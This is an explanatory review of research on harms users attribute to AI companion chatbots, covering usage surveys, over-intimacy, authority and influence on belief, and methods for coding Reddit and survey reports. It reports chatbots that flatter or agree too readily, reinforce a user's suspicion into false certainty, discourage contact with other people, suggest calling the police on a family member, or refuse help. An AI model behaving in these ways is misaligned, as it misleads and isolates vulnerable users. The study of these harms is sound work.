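# Perceived harms from AI companion chatbots: over-intimacy, authority and influence on belief

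## AI companions, the roles they play and what users call harm

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for an ongoing social or emotional relationship, whether or not its maker built it for that. People use companions as friends, romantic partners, coaches and therapists, sometimes every day and for years. Many say the relationship does them good, but others say it hurt them because they could not stop using the chatbot, followed advice they now regret, or came to believe something false. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction collect and sort these accounts and try to work out which features of the relationship explain them.

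Some companions are dedicated products. Replika, which launched in 2017, lets users design an avatar, name it and choose a relationship type such as friend or romantic partner. It grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to more than 30 million by August 2024, according to *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026). Character.AI offers a large catalogue of personas, many written by other users. Companies market general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude mainly for work, study and search, but people also turn these into companions by giving them a name and a personality, or by confiding in them regularly.

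In practice, people use companion apps and general-purpose chatbots for overlapping purposes. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 heavy users, half on ChatGPT and half on Replika, and interviewed 30. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and some used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. In *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) studied a Reddit forum for people with AI romantic partners. The forum has over 75,000 members, and their partners run mainly on ChatGPT, so a count of companion-app customers would miss most members.

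### How many people use companions, and why

Published estimates of how many people use AI for companionship range from 4% to 72%. Most of this variation comes from what each pollster counts as companionship, and some comes from differences in respondents' ages.

The lowest figure is for American adults. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 of them in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Only 4% of adults used them for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five got emotional support from a chatbot.

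*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), published three months later by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, put the figure at 27% of internet-using adults. Its definition was broad, covering anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including entertainment. Within this group, 66% had used AI for entertainment, 32% to discuss their feelings, 20% when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. As shares of all online adults, about 5% turn to AI when lonely and about 9% discuss their feelings with it, which mostly removes the disagreement with Pew.

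The figures for teenagers are higher and harder to reconcile. The best-known is from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by the advocacy group Common Sense Media. It found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% did so a few times a month or more. These figures include the use of ChatGPT or Claude "as companions". According to a summary of the same survey in Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*, 33% had used companions for social interaction and relationships. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), which surveyed the same age group in autumn 2025 about specific uses of chatbots, found that 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

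Newer surveys lean towards the upper end of that range. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that, in March 2026, 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, or about a third of all children that age. Gallup polled more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion, according to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Overall, the surveys suggest that roughly one in 25 American adults uses a chatbot for companionship in the ordinary sense, and that somewhere between an eighth and a third of teenagers discuss emotional matters with one.

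The prevalence of romantic use is the least settled. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* reports that 15% of young American adults who were dating, engaged or married regularly chatted with an AI that simulates a romantic partner, based on a survey of 2,431 people aged 18 to 30. The Elon figures imply only 2% or 3% of online adults of all ages. The younger sample explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

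Teenagers mostly give light reasons for using companions. In the 2025 Common Sense survey, the top reasons were entertainment (30%), curiosity (28%) and advice (18%). Committed adult users give more serious reasons. Those whom Manoli and colleagues studied liked the chatbot's humanlike emotional resonance and personalized replies, but they also valued its constant availability and endless patience, which no human friend can offer. Lee and colleagues interviewed 13 people with AI companions, recruited through enthusiasts' communities. Six described past trauma as part of why the relationship works for them, and eight volunteered that they were autistic or had ADHD. This sample cannot represent millions of users, but it does show who is likely to take part when researchers look for intense relationships.

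Reported benefits outnumber reported harms by a wide margin. In the Elon survey, 77% of companion users said they often or sometimes feel better after talking to AI, and 65% feel comforted, while 16% often or sometimes feel worse. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which some users credit a companion with easing their loneliness or suicidal thoughts. Lee and colleagues survey literature in which others describe personal growth and a chance to explore an identity they could not try out elsewhere. The Elon numbers need some discounting because the sample excluded anyone who gave up on AI more than six months earlier, perhaps after a bad experience, and many of those included used AI only for amusement. Young people in the Gallup poll were less enthusiastic, and in most countries they were more likely to rate the quality of their AI companionship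 as middling than as either high or low.

### Companion roles

A companion role is the human role that a user treats the companion as having, such as friend, romantic partner, coach, guardian or therapist. The product may suggest a role, as Replika does with its menu of relationship types, but the user decides. For example, one person may use ChatGPT as a search engine while another treats it as a husband.

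Roles matter because people expect different things from each one. They expect a therapist to keep confidences and to recognize when a problem needs more than talking, they expect a friend to still be around next month, and they allow a coach to push them. The same message can therefore be welcome in one role and hurtful in another. "You should leave him" is ordinary from a friend, alarming from a therapist, and means something different from a chatbot playing a jealous lover. One research team has compared the harms users report across ten such roles.

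Users do not always have a word for the role their chatbot plays. In the Elon poll, 31% of companion users said they considered their chatbot a friend, 53% said they did not, and 15% said it was more complicated. A single companion can also play several roles in one evening, such as helping a user plan a diet and later discussing their divorce.

### What counts as harm

A perceived harm is a negative consequence of using a companion that a user describes or a researcher infers from the user's account. The definition leaves open whether the companion caused the consequence, which can rarely be determined from user reports alone.

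The word "harm" tends to cover four things: something the chatbot did, a habit the user formed, a bad outcome in the user's life, and the user's statement that such an outcome occurred. The Elon questionnaire has examples of each. The 35% of companion users who say their bot at times agrees with them too much, and the 6% who say it discourages them from talking with other people, are describing the chatbot's behavior. The 24% who would miss being able to discuss personal matters with it a lot are describing reliance. The 7% who say it at times makes them feel lonely are describing an outcome, and the word "makes" implies that the chatbot caused it. All of these are users' own statements, and nobody checked the chat logs for flattery or measured anyone's loneliness.

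The four do not always occur together. A chatbot can flatter a user who laughs it off, which is a questionable act with no bad outcome. When the companion app Soulmate closed, users reported grief, anxiety and lost sleep, although the chatbot had done nothing to them.

Nguyen and colleagues define emotional reliance as the extent to which a person turns to an AI for emotional support and regulation, and they do not treat it as a problem in itself. They call it emotional overreliance when it becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's autonomy. In 114 conversations donated by Replika and Character.AI users, they found at least one behavior related to overreliance in 63.2%, but visible harm to the user or the user's relationships in only 10.5%. Some of that difference must come from the method, since a transcript shows damage to an offline friendship only if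 the user mentions it. Still, counting every sign of overreliance as harm would have produced about six times as many harmful conversations.

Users' accounts of a companion's effects can be better or worse than the actual effects. One user may blame the companion for loneliness that was there first, while another may lose touch with friends over a year and describe the companion as the best thing in that year. Surveys that measure well-being separately don't rely on users to judge these effects, but they may not establish cause. The JED Foundation, a mental health group, surveyed 5,500 American students aged 9 to 17 and found poorer mental health among those who used AI when in emotional distress. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), the foundation's head of research says the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to the distress or distressed students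 turn to AI.

### Three sources of harm

Three features of a companion's role recur in explanations of why users come to harm: over-intimacy, authority and epistemic influence.

Over-intimacy is closeness that the user comes to experience as dependence, distress, pressure or a crossed boundary. For example, a widower might say good night to his companion chatbot every evening. After some months, he leaves dinners early to get home to it, panics when his phone dies, and dislikes how he now spends his week. He welcomed the affection at the start and may still welcome it. The closeness is excessive because of how he experiences it, so over-intimacy cannot be defined by a fixed number of hours or endearments.

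A companion has the authority to tell a user what to do when the user puts its judgment above their own. For example, a student might ask her AI coach whether to drop out of her course, think its advice to drop out is wrong, and follow it anyway because the coach "knows me better than I do". Asking for advice does not by itself give a companion authority. In the Elon survey, 53% of companion users turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, but the question does not distinguish those who weigh the advice from those who obey it.

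Epistemic influence is a companion's effect on what the user believes about the world, other people or themselves. In a hypothetical example, a man mentions to his companion that two colleagues had lunch without him. The companion sympathizes and agrees that this sounds like exclusion. He brings more evidence the next day, and it agrees again. Within three weeks he is certain that there is a campaign against him, which he had first suggested only as a guess.

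Everyday talk of "trusting the chatbot" combines two kinds of authority: authority over action (what to do) and authority over belief (what is true). A referee has authority over action, since players must leave the field when sent off even if they are sure the call was wrong. A weather forecaster has authority over belief, since people believe the forecast and then decide for themselves what to do. The student obeyed without believing, while the man changed his beliefs without receiving any instructions. Below, "authority" on its own means authority over action. Authority over belief falls under epistemic influence, which is a wider category because a companion can also shift beliefs without any standing as an expert, merely by agreeing often enough.

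The three sources of perceived harm reinforce one another. Closeness can make a companion's advice carry more weight, and a new belief about colleagues can give a user a reason to resign. But each source calls for different evidence. Dependence may show in how someone uses the companion over months, authority may show in decisions they made against their own judgment, and epistemic influence may show in a comparison of their beliefs before and after using the companion.

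### Griffiths' six components of addiction

Several research teams study over-intimacy using a checklist from research on gambling and other behavioral addictions. The psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed that such addictions share six components.

Salience means the activity becomes the most important thing in the person's life and occupies their thoughts even when they are doing something else. Mood modification means the person uses the activity to change how they feel, either to lift their mood or to numb themselves. Tolerance means they need more and more of it to get the same effect. Withdrawal is the irritability, low mood or physical discomfort they feel when they stop or suddenly cut down. Conflict covers quarrels with other people over the activity, damage to work, school or other interests, and the person's own struggle with a habit they want to control. Relapse is a return to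 the old pattern after a period of abstinence or control.

Griffiths reserved the word addiction for behavior that shows all six components, and researchers dispute whether it fits companion use. Coders usually record the components separately, and some are stronger warning signs than others. Mood modification is close to the ordinary purpose of a companion. In the Elon group, 51% agreed that talking to AI helps them feel better when stressed or upset. Conflict and relapse are stronger signs because they involve harm or a failed attempt to stop. Survey questions that seem to measure one component can also measure something else. When Common Sense Media asked young AI users in 2026 how hard a month without AI would be, 20% said very or somewhat hard, as did 42% of daily users. These answers are predictions, not reports of withdrawal, and many of those children would mainly miss help with homework.

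## How researchers turn user reports into coded harms

To turn users' complaints into a table of harms, researchers have to decide where to look for complaints, what counts as one case, which labels to use and how much disagreement over those labels to accept. Most use thematic analysis, in which they label passages of text with short descriptions called codes and then group the codes into recurring themes. They define each code, and when it applies, in a written list called a codebook. All of these choices affect how much harm a study finds and what kind.

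### Where the reports come from

Much of the material comes from Reddit, where users post under pseudonyms in topic forums called subreddits. People write there, without a researcher's prompting, about habits they might hide from friends. But only people with something to tell write a post, and researchers rarely learn their age or medical history. App-store reviews are also plentiful but are shorter and often about prices or bugs.

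The way researchers search for posts affects which reports they find. For *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) looked for accounts from people who turn to chatbots in severe distress. They started with 3.3 million posts from 33 subreddits and used software to convert each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. They kept a post if it had a sentence close in meaning to their examples of AI use and one close to their examples of severe distress, which left 2,008 posts. The filter was deliberately loose. The team accepted a cutoff if at least half of the 20 weakest matches it let through mentioned the subject, so someone still has to read the posts to check that they are relevant.

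A keyword search for user reports can return many posts about other things. For *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) searched companion subreddits for phrases such as "soulmate" and "can't live without", which should favor posts about relationships, but only 45% of the 5,504 posts analyzed were about the poster's own chatbot. The rest were about technical problems, other people's bots or companions in general.

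Surveys let researchers ask for the details they need. Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *From Lived Experience to Insight*, surveyed 283 people, nearly all recruited through a paid user-testing platform. The platform's screening admitted only adults who had lived experience of mental health problems and had already suffered a negative psychological impact from a chatbot. The survey can therefore show what kinds of harm people describe, but not how common harm is. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 reports submitted through an online form, which also accepted accounts from parents, siblings and partners. Relatives can report a user's death, but they have to infer what the user believed.

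Interviews let researchers ask follow-up questions. For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 62 hours of interviews with 30 people in romantic or intimate relationships with an AI, recruited from the Chinese platform rednote. Participants had to be in an ongoing relationship, so the study excludes people who had left one in distress. Donated chat logs contain what the chatbot actually wrote, and Nguyen and colleagues code theirs using the Taxonomy of Relational Risks.

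### What counts as one case

If a woman posts four times about the same breakup with her AI companion, researchers who count posts record four cases, while those who count people record one. Pang and colleagues count people, so a figure of 8 means that eight of the 30 participants said at least one thing that fitted the code. Chandra and colleagues count episodes and let each respondent describe up to three. After removing unusable answers, they had 290 episodes from 279 people, so counting people instead would make little difference. The choice can matter a great deal in forum studies, where a few prolific posters may supply many of the cases.

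Researchers also decide whether a case can have more than one code. Varadarajan and colleagues give the example of someone who turns to a chatbot because they are lonely and cannot afford therapy, finds it comforting, and worries that the habit is getting out of control. Their scheme records all of this. If a scheme allowed only one main theme per post and the coder chose loneliness, the worry about control would not be counted. Percentages from the two kinds of scheme are therefore not comparable, even when the codes have the same names.

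### From first labels to a codebook

Researchers usually start with open coding, reading part of the material without a fixed list of codes and labeling whatever seems important. This step is inductive because the codes come from the data. Most studies of companion chatbots then add a deductive step, applying the list they built on a small sample to the rest of the material.

Pang and colleagues had three coders label the fifteen longest interviews independently. The coders then met regularly over seven weeks to compare labels, merge duplicates and settle disagreements. They had begun, for example, with a code about the realness of the interaction, but participants kept saying that the chatbot's language was what moved them, so the coders renamed it "Power of words". The finished codebook has 57 codes in eight themes. Each has a decision rule, which tells a coder what must be present before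 the code applies. These are its codes for harmful or doubtful effects:

| Code | What must be present | Participants (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency Formation | The user's recognition of their own dependency, or behavior that suggests it | 8 |
| Social Desire Reduction | Attribution of reduced social engagement to the AI's availability | 8 |
| Emotional Cocooning | A pattern of narrowing emotional range or perspective | 6 |
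| Healing or Hiding | Emotional processing and avoidant withdrawal together, with no clear resolution | 6 |
| Self-Centred Drift | Attribution of increased self-centredness to the AI relationship | 4 |
| Financial Entanglement | Spending as a factor in staying, or in being unable to leave | 4 |
| Displacement of Care | Attribution of neglected dependents or duties to the AI's availability | 2 |

Three of these rules require someone to blame the AI, so the codes record a belief about cause. If eight people receive the code Social Desire Reduction, that doesn't show that their companions made them less sociable. The rules also don't specify whether the participant or the coder must make the attribution. Dependency Formation allows either, so it can include a participant who would deny being dependent.

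The same codebook also has codes for benefits, such as practicing social skills with the AI (9 participants) and learning something about oneself (10), which a codebook limited to harms would miss. The primary researchers belong to the culture they studied, and two had experimented with AI intimacy themselves. The researchers say this helped participants speak openly but could have made their own interpretations too favorable, so they tested each emerging theme against passages that contradicted it.

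Chandra and colleagues built a taxonomy with separate lists of 19 AI behaviors, 21 psychological impacts and 15 contexts. Two of them open-coded about a quarter of the survey responses, four refined the categories, and the whole team agreed on the final codebook. Seven people with lived experience of mental health problems then checked it and suggested safer designs in three one-hour workshops. One survey respondent's chatbot recommended calling the police on their mother after an argument, and the respondent stopped trusting AI advice. The behavior here is a harmful suggestion and the impact is an erosion of trust, which a codebook with a single list of harms would have to merge.

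Listing behaviors and impacts separately also shows that one behavior can have different impacts, and that different behaviors can have the same impact. Chandra and colleagues wrote short composite stories based on the responses. In two of them, harmful suggestions led one user to lose trust in AI and led to physical harm for another, who was struggling with her body image. In two others, the AI refused to help one user and was overbearingly insistent with another, and both felt they had lost their individuality. The stories illustrate what respondents described but do not test whether context explains the different impacts. Most of the episodes also fall outside companionship in the narrow sense, since 70% involved ChatGPT and the most common purpose was getting advice. Still, respondents said that about half the episodes interfered with their daily activities, and that 7.6% had effects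 lasting up to a year or more.

### Agreement between coders

If two people apply the same codebook to the same post and reach different results, either the post or the codebook is ambiguous. Researchers therefore have several coders label a sample independently and measure how often they agree. The raw percentage of agreement can overstate how reliable the coding is. If 95% of posts contain no harm, two coders who label everything "no harm" without reading will agree every time. Chance-corrected statistics account for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

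Fleiss' kappa does so for three or more coders:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ, the observed agreement, is the share of coder pairs who gave a post the same label, averaged over all posts. Pₑ, the agreement expected by chance, is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all votes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose three coders read four posts and decide whether each describes a harm. The posts get 3, 3, 2 and 0 votes for harm. All three pairs of coders agree on the first, second and fourth posts, so each of those scores 1. Only one pair agrees on the third, so it scores 1/3. Average agreement is (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1) / 4 = .833. Eight of the twelve votes are for harm and four are against, so the agreement expected by chance is (8/12)² + (4/12)² = .556. Kappa is (.833 − .556) / (1 − .556) = .625, which means the coders' agreement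 is five eighths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The correction for chance agreement is larger when one label dominates. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, coders agreed in 91.4% of cases on whether the user believed the AI was conscious, but Cohen's kappa, the version of kappa for two coders, was only .64. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 76%, as would happen if each coder chose the more common answer in roughly 86% of cases.

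Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of labels for every item and treats all disagreements as equally serious. Researchers prefer Krippendorff's alpha when some coders skipped some items, or when the labels form a scale, so that confusing "mild" with "severe" should count as a larger disagreement than confusing "mild" with "moderate". Alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and corrects for small samples. For the four posts above, alpha is .656 and kappa is .625, and the difference shrinks as the sample grows.

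Values above about .6 conventionally count as substantial agreement between coders, but this threshold is not very informative for rare harms. Nguyen and colleagues report an alpha of .531 for compulsive return to the chatbot and .612 for boundary violations, but their final data contain only one confirmed instance of each. High agreement also doesn't guarantee correct labels, because coders can misread a report in the same way.

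Some researchers deliberately omit the agreement statistic. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of romantic roleplay on Character.AI, reports a kappa of .82 for its coding of character descriptions. The team calculated none for Reddit posts because it wanted to capture the range of users' experiences rather than count them. This is reasonable as long as nobody later quotes the themes as percentages.

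### Saturation

Researchers who build a codebook from a sample usually stop adding codes at saturation, the point at which new material no longer yields new ones. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) proposes a way to measure this. The researcher first codes a base set of items and counts the distinct codes. The researcher then codes further items in runs of a fixed length and divides the number of new codes in each run by the number in the base set. If the base set produced 40 codes and the next run adds two, the new information is 5%. Researchers commonly stop at 5% or below, according to *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, an Australian study of aged-care homes that used the method.

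Saturation applies only to the pool the items came from. If 25 more posts from a forum for people trying to quit add no new codes, posts from a forum for contented users might still add a dozen. *Saturation in qualitative research*, a review of the concept, also warns of false saturation, in which new codes stop appearing before the researcher understands how the codes relate to each other. According to the review, this risk is greatest for new topics, and harm from AI companions is a new topic.

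### Hand coding chatbot addiction on Reddit

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used all of these steps in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. They first searched the web for "AI", "chatbot" and "addiction", then used the results to find more keywords and relevant subreddits. From each subreddit they took the 100 posts whose embeddings were closest to a query about AI addiction, and the lead researcher screened these by hand. Adding up to three top comments per post gave 794 entries from 14 subreddits, written between the release of ChatGPT and April 2025.

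Three coders built the first codebook from 50 entries and then independently coded another 85, with a Fleiss' kappa of .69. They had also met a strict standard for saturation, with 25 consecutive entries adding no new code. When they reviewed their disagreements, they found that many involved posts about chatbot addiction in general by people who did not say they had experienced it. One coder might treat such a post as evidence of a symptom while another set it aside. The team therefore restricted the analysis to self-reports, coded a third sample of 78 entries, and reached a kappa of .78. The new rule probably explains much of the improvement, although the coders had also had more practice and the entries were different.

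The researchers then divided the remaining 581 entries among themselves, so nearly three quarters of the data had no second independent coder. The agreement score for the final rule comes from the 78 entries alone. They judged 334 of the 794 entries relevant.

Shen and colleagues sorted most of the cases into three types. In Escapist Roleplay (125 entries), users become absorbed in fictional worlds and characters they create with the chatbot. In Pseudosocial Companion (86), they become attached to the chatbot as if it were a friend, relative or partner. In Epistemic Rabbit Hole (13), they compulsively ask it open-ended questions. About a third of the relevant entries fit none of these types. The types also overlap. If a user was attached to a chatbot but wrote mainly about using it for story arcs with several characters, the coders chose Escapist Roleplay as the main type.

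To explain all three types, the team proposes the AI Genie phenomenon, in which users can get anything they want with minimal effort. It has three parts: the supply of topics, characters and conversations is practically limitless, users can customize all of it, and they need only type a prompt. One user described constantly thinking about how to continue the "countless" stories they had started. The idea fits such accounts well, but the study has no comparison group. Millions of people use the same limitless, customizable chatbots without reporting a problem, so the AI Genie cannot by itself explain why some users lose control.

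Of the 334 relevant entries, 197 mentioned at least one symptom. Shen and colleagues give percentages of those 197, which makes each symptom look more common than it is among all the relevant entries:

| Symptom | Entries | Share of the 197 with symptoms | Share of all 334 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience (the chatbot dominates thoughts and behavior) | 109 | 55% | 33% |
| Conflict with other activities | 63 | 32% | 19% |
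| Difficulty managing emotions | 47 | 24% | 14% |
| Relapse | 45 | 23% | 13% |
| Withdrawal | 38 | 19% | 11% |
| Mood modification | 28 | 14% | 8% |
| Changes in thinking or mental ability | 24 | 12% | 7% |

Six entries also described a change in personality, and two described dreams about using a chatbot while trying to quit. Difficulty with emotions was more common in the companion type (36% of entries with symptoms) than in roleplay (17%).

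The table includes every one of Griffiths' six components of addiction except tolerance. Users seldom said they needed ever more time to get the same effect, but they did describe opening more parallel chats and using the chatbot for more purposes. Shen and colleagues suggest that tolerance may take this form with chatbots, but it may also be absent from these reports.

The team concludes that chatbot addiction is a real behavioral addiction, and cites the symptoms in reply to critics who see too little evidence of impairment. The posts do contain such evidence, including neglected schoolwork and repeated failed attempts to quit. But the resemblance to addiction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team searched for posts about addiction and took many of its symptom codes from the addiction literature. Researchers who searched for "grief" and used a bereavement checklist might have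 found grief in some of the same accounts.

The findings on recovery rest on small numbers, with only 79 entries rating an attempt to cut down. Deleting the app or otherwise breaking the habit helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. Replacing the chatbot with writing, fan communities or other hobbies helped in 18 of 19 cases and seemed to suit roleplayers best. Seeking out real relationships helped in all four companion cases but none of the three roleplay cases. These results suggest treatments to test in a trial, and they may miss people who quit successfully and stopped posting.

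### Coding with language models

Three people can code 794 entries by hand, but 50,000 would take them years, so many researchers now use language models. In the simplest setup, the model receives the codebook and one post and returns a code and a reason. Fabes had three models from different companies code every post independently and accepted any label that two of them chose. When a model labeled the user's emotional tone, it had to list the words that supported the label, and software checked that those words appeared in the post.

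All three models agreed on only 49% to 60% of the posts, depending on the question. The average kappa between pairs of models was .49 for whether the post concerned the user's own bot, .47 for emotional tone and .60 for topic. Before running the models on all 5,504 posts, Fabes had tested them on a smaller batch and coded 125 of those posts by hand without seeing the models' labels. About 87% of the labels matched. The sample deliberately included many posts on which the models had disagreed, so agreement may be higher on ordinary posts. But Fabes, the study's author, was the only human coder. Disagreements also led to changes in the codebook, so the 87% does not come from a fresh test of the final version.

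Researchers who don't yet have a codebook can use software to suggest categories. A clustering algorithm groups passages with similar embeddings, and a person or a language model reads a sample from each cluster and names it. Passages in the same cluster use similar language but don't always describe similar harms. For example, a happy user and a desperate one might both write "I talk to him all night."

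Models can also propose themes. In *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a survey of software developers, three models each suggested themes, researchers approved a combined codebook, and the models then applied it. Agreement between the models (alpha) ranged from .81 to .97. Requests for software tools are probably much easier to classify than feelings about a companion, so these scores don't transfer to harm reports.

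Human validation means checking a sample of the model's labels against a person's. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a team member coded 111 chatbot replies without knowing the model's labels or which chatbot had written each reply. Some behaviors were uncommon enough that a random sample might have contained hardly any, so the team drew 32 replies from each of three groups that the model had labeled with such behaviors, and 15 at random from the rest. The coder and the model agreed substantially, with kappa above .60 on the questions that mattered to the study. According to the paper, a sample enriched in this way measures agreement on difficult cases, not how often the behaviors occur.

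Multi-agent thematic analysis divides the work among several instances of a language model. Thematic-LM, for example, uses some instances as coders, others as reviewers and others as aggregators that combine the codes. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) applied a multi-agent method to 2,428 posts from the subreddits r/ChatbotAddiction and r/AIDangers. They gave each post one main theme and arrived at 14 themes in five broader dimensions. Difficulty with self-regulation was the largest, at 38.6%.

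The 38.6% is a share of 1,185, the sum of the published theme counts, which is about half the number of posts collected. The themes also include fear of human extinction and of losing jobs to AI, which are worries about the technology rather than harms from a companion. Zhu and colleagues leave annotation by human experts to future work. Their themes are useful for seeing what people in these forums discuss, but not for estimating how often chatbots cause dependence.

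It is also unclear whether several LLM agents code better than one. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (Borchers, Tajik and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 77,000 coding decisions by agents with human labels of math tutoring sessions. The study used six small open models and varied the agents' personas (assertive, empathetic or neutral) and the randomness of their output. These settings changed how quickly the agents agreed but did not reliably improve accuracy, and in most conditions a single agent matched or outperformed the group.

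Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, had two AI agents code texts from education, law, sociology and medicine, then debate the cases where they disagreed. Accuracy was higher when codebooks were shorter and when debates were intense and remained unresolved, so quick agreement between agents is not a sign that they are right. The study did not use posts about companion chatbots, where a worried user and a contented one may use the same words.

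### Correcting counts of rare harms

A model can label most posts correctly and still badly overstate a rare harm. Two error rates matter here. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful posts that the model flags, and specificity is the share of harmless posts that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged posts are a mixture of real cases and false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes this out for language-model labels:

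apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In an invented example, a model flags 12% of posts as reports of harm, with a sensitivity of .90 and a specificity of .93. The true rate is (.12 + .93 − 1) / (.90 + .93 − 1) = .05 / .83, or about 6%. Among 1,000 posts, about 60 would be real reports, and the model would flag 54 of them. It would also wrongly flag 66 of the other 940 posts, or 7%. The model classifies about 93% of all posts correctly, but more than half of the posts it flags are mistakes, and the uncorrected rate is twice the true one.

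With these same error rates, the model would overcount any harm present in fewer than about 41% of posts and undercount any harm more common than that. Most harms from companion chatbots are probably well below that level in a general sample, so uncorrected counts will tend to be too high.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the model's error rates. Suppose the researchers estimated the specificity of .93 from 100 harmless posts. A 95% confidence interval would then run from about .86 to .97, and the corrected rate could range from zero to about 10%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the result becomes unstable when sensitivity plus specificity is only slightly above 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. It also describes an alternative, prediction-powered inference, which starts from the rate in a human-labeled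 sample and uses the model's labels on the larger set to make that estimate more precise.

The correction fails for very rare events. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of harm to pregnant women and fetuses in police crash reports, warns that when about one record in a thousand is a true case, false alarms outnumber true cases unless specificity is almost perfect. A specificity of .93 would produce about 70 false alarms for each true case. Suicides and psychotic episodes linked to companions could easily be this rare in a general collection of posts. Researchers can narrow the pool before counting, as that study did, or have people read every flagged case.

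The validation sample must also resemble the collection it represents. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that if some items are harder to label than others, error rates from a convenience sample will be wrong for the whole collection, and so will any correction based on them. A model tested on plain-spoken posts from a recovery forum might do much worse on roleplay, where "he hurt me" can be a line of fiction. Researchers avoid this by sampling and weighting the validation posts the same way as those in the main study.

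### When labeling errors change a study's conclusion

Researchers often go beyond counting reports and test whether one group reports more harm than another. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labeling errors by language models lead to wrong conclusions in such tests in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They repeated 37 labeling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 language models, producing 13 million labels, and used these to test 2,361 hypotheses. About 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the best models they tried, and about half were wrong with small models. The most common error was missing a real difference, but some conclusions reported differences that did not exist.

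The models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones should do better, since more accurate models led to fewer wrong conclusions. How much better is uncertain, because labeling accuracy accounted for only 8% of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion that the researchers could explain. The task itself accounted for 21%, and the wording of the prompt for less than 1%. The risk was about 5% for detecting humor but over 65% for classifying ideology in some setups. It was no lower for tasks on which human coders agreed well, so a high kappa between human coders does not show that a model's labels are safe to use.

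The freedom to choose among models and prompts also makes results easy to manipulate. By selecting from the combinations they tested, Baumann and colleagues could make a nonexistent difference look statistically significant in 94% of cases and reverse the direction of a real one in 68%. They recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried. Of the 85 papers they reviewed that recommend language models for labeling, 48 disregarded validation.

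When researchers used just 100 human labels and no model labels, false positives fell to about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections also controlled false positives, but they could raise the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

Wrong conclusions were most likely, at close to 70%, for results near the threshold of statistical significance, and less likely for large differences. Fabes found no emotional language in 85% of posts about bots in general but in only 33% of posts about the user's own bot. A gap that wide would probably remain despite a fair number of labeling errors, but a gap of a few percentage points, such as one between users who treat a chatbot as a friend and users who treat it as a coach, might not.

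## Which harms users report from which companion roles

In *Frictionless Love* (2026), Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs used a language model to analyze almost 250,000 Reddit posts and compared the harms users described across ten companion roles. Users complained more often about emotional upset and crossed boundaries when the chatbot was a friend, romantic partner or soulmate, and about control, aggression and safety when it was a coach, guardian or caretaker. Signs that a chatbot was disrupting someone's daily life were most common with chatbots in the coach role.

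The researchers interpret the pattern as showing that these harms stem from over-intimacy, authority and influence on belief. They did not code any of the three as a variable, so the support for this interpretation depends on how they identified the roles and harms.

### From posts to interactions

The team searched Reddit for "AI companion", "AI boyfriend", "AI girlfriend", "chatbot relationship" and "virtual partner", and found 70 subreddits. They kept the seven that had at least 6,000 members, dealt with social rather than technical uses of chatbots, and consisted of members' accounts of their own daily experience. They then downloaded 248,830 posts, dating from the start of each subreddit until October 2025.

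The Replika forum supplied 62% of the posts and the Character.AI forum 28%, while r/therapyGPT supplied only 639 posts. The Replika posts go back to 2017, so some of them describe chatbots far simpler than today's. The team sampled posts from the Character.AI forum only if their popularity score (upvotes minus downvotes) was above 25, which probably favors jokes and outrage over less dramatic accounts of distress.

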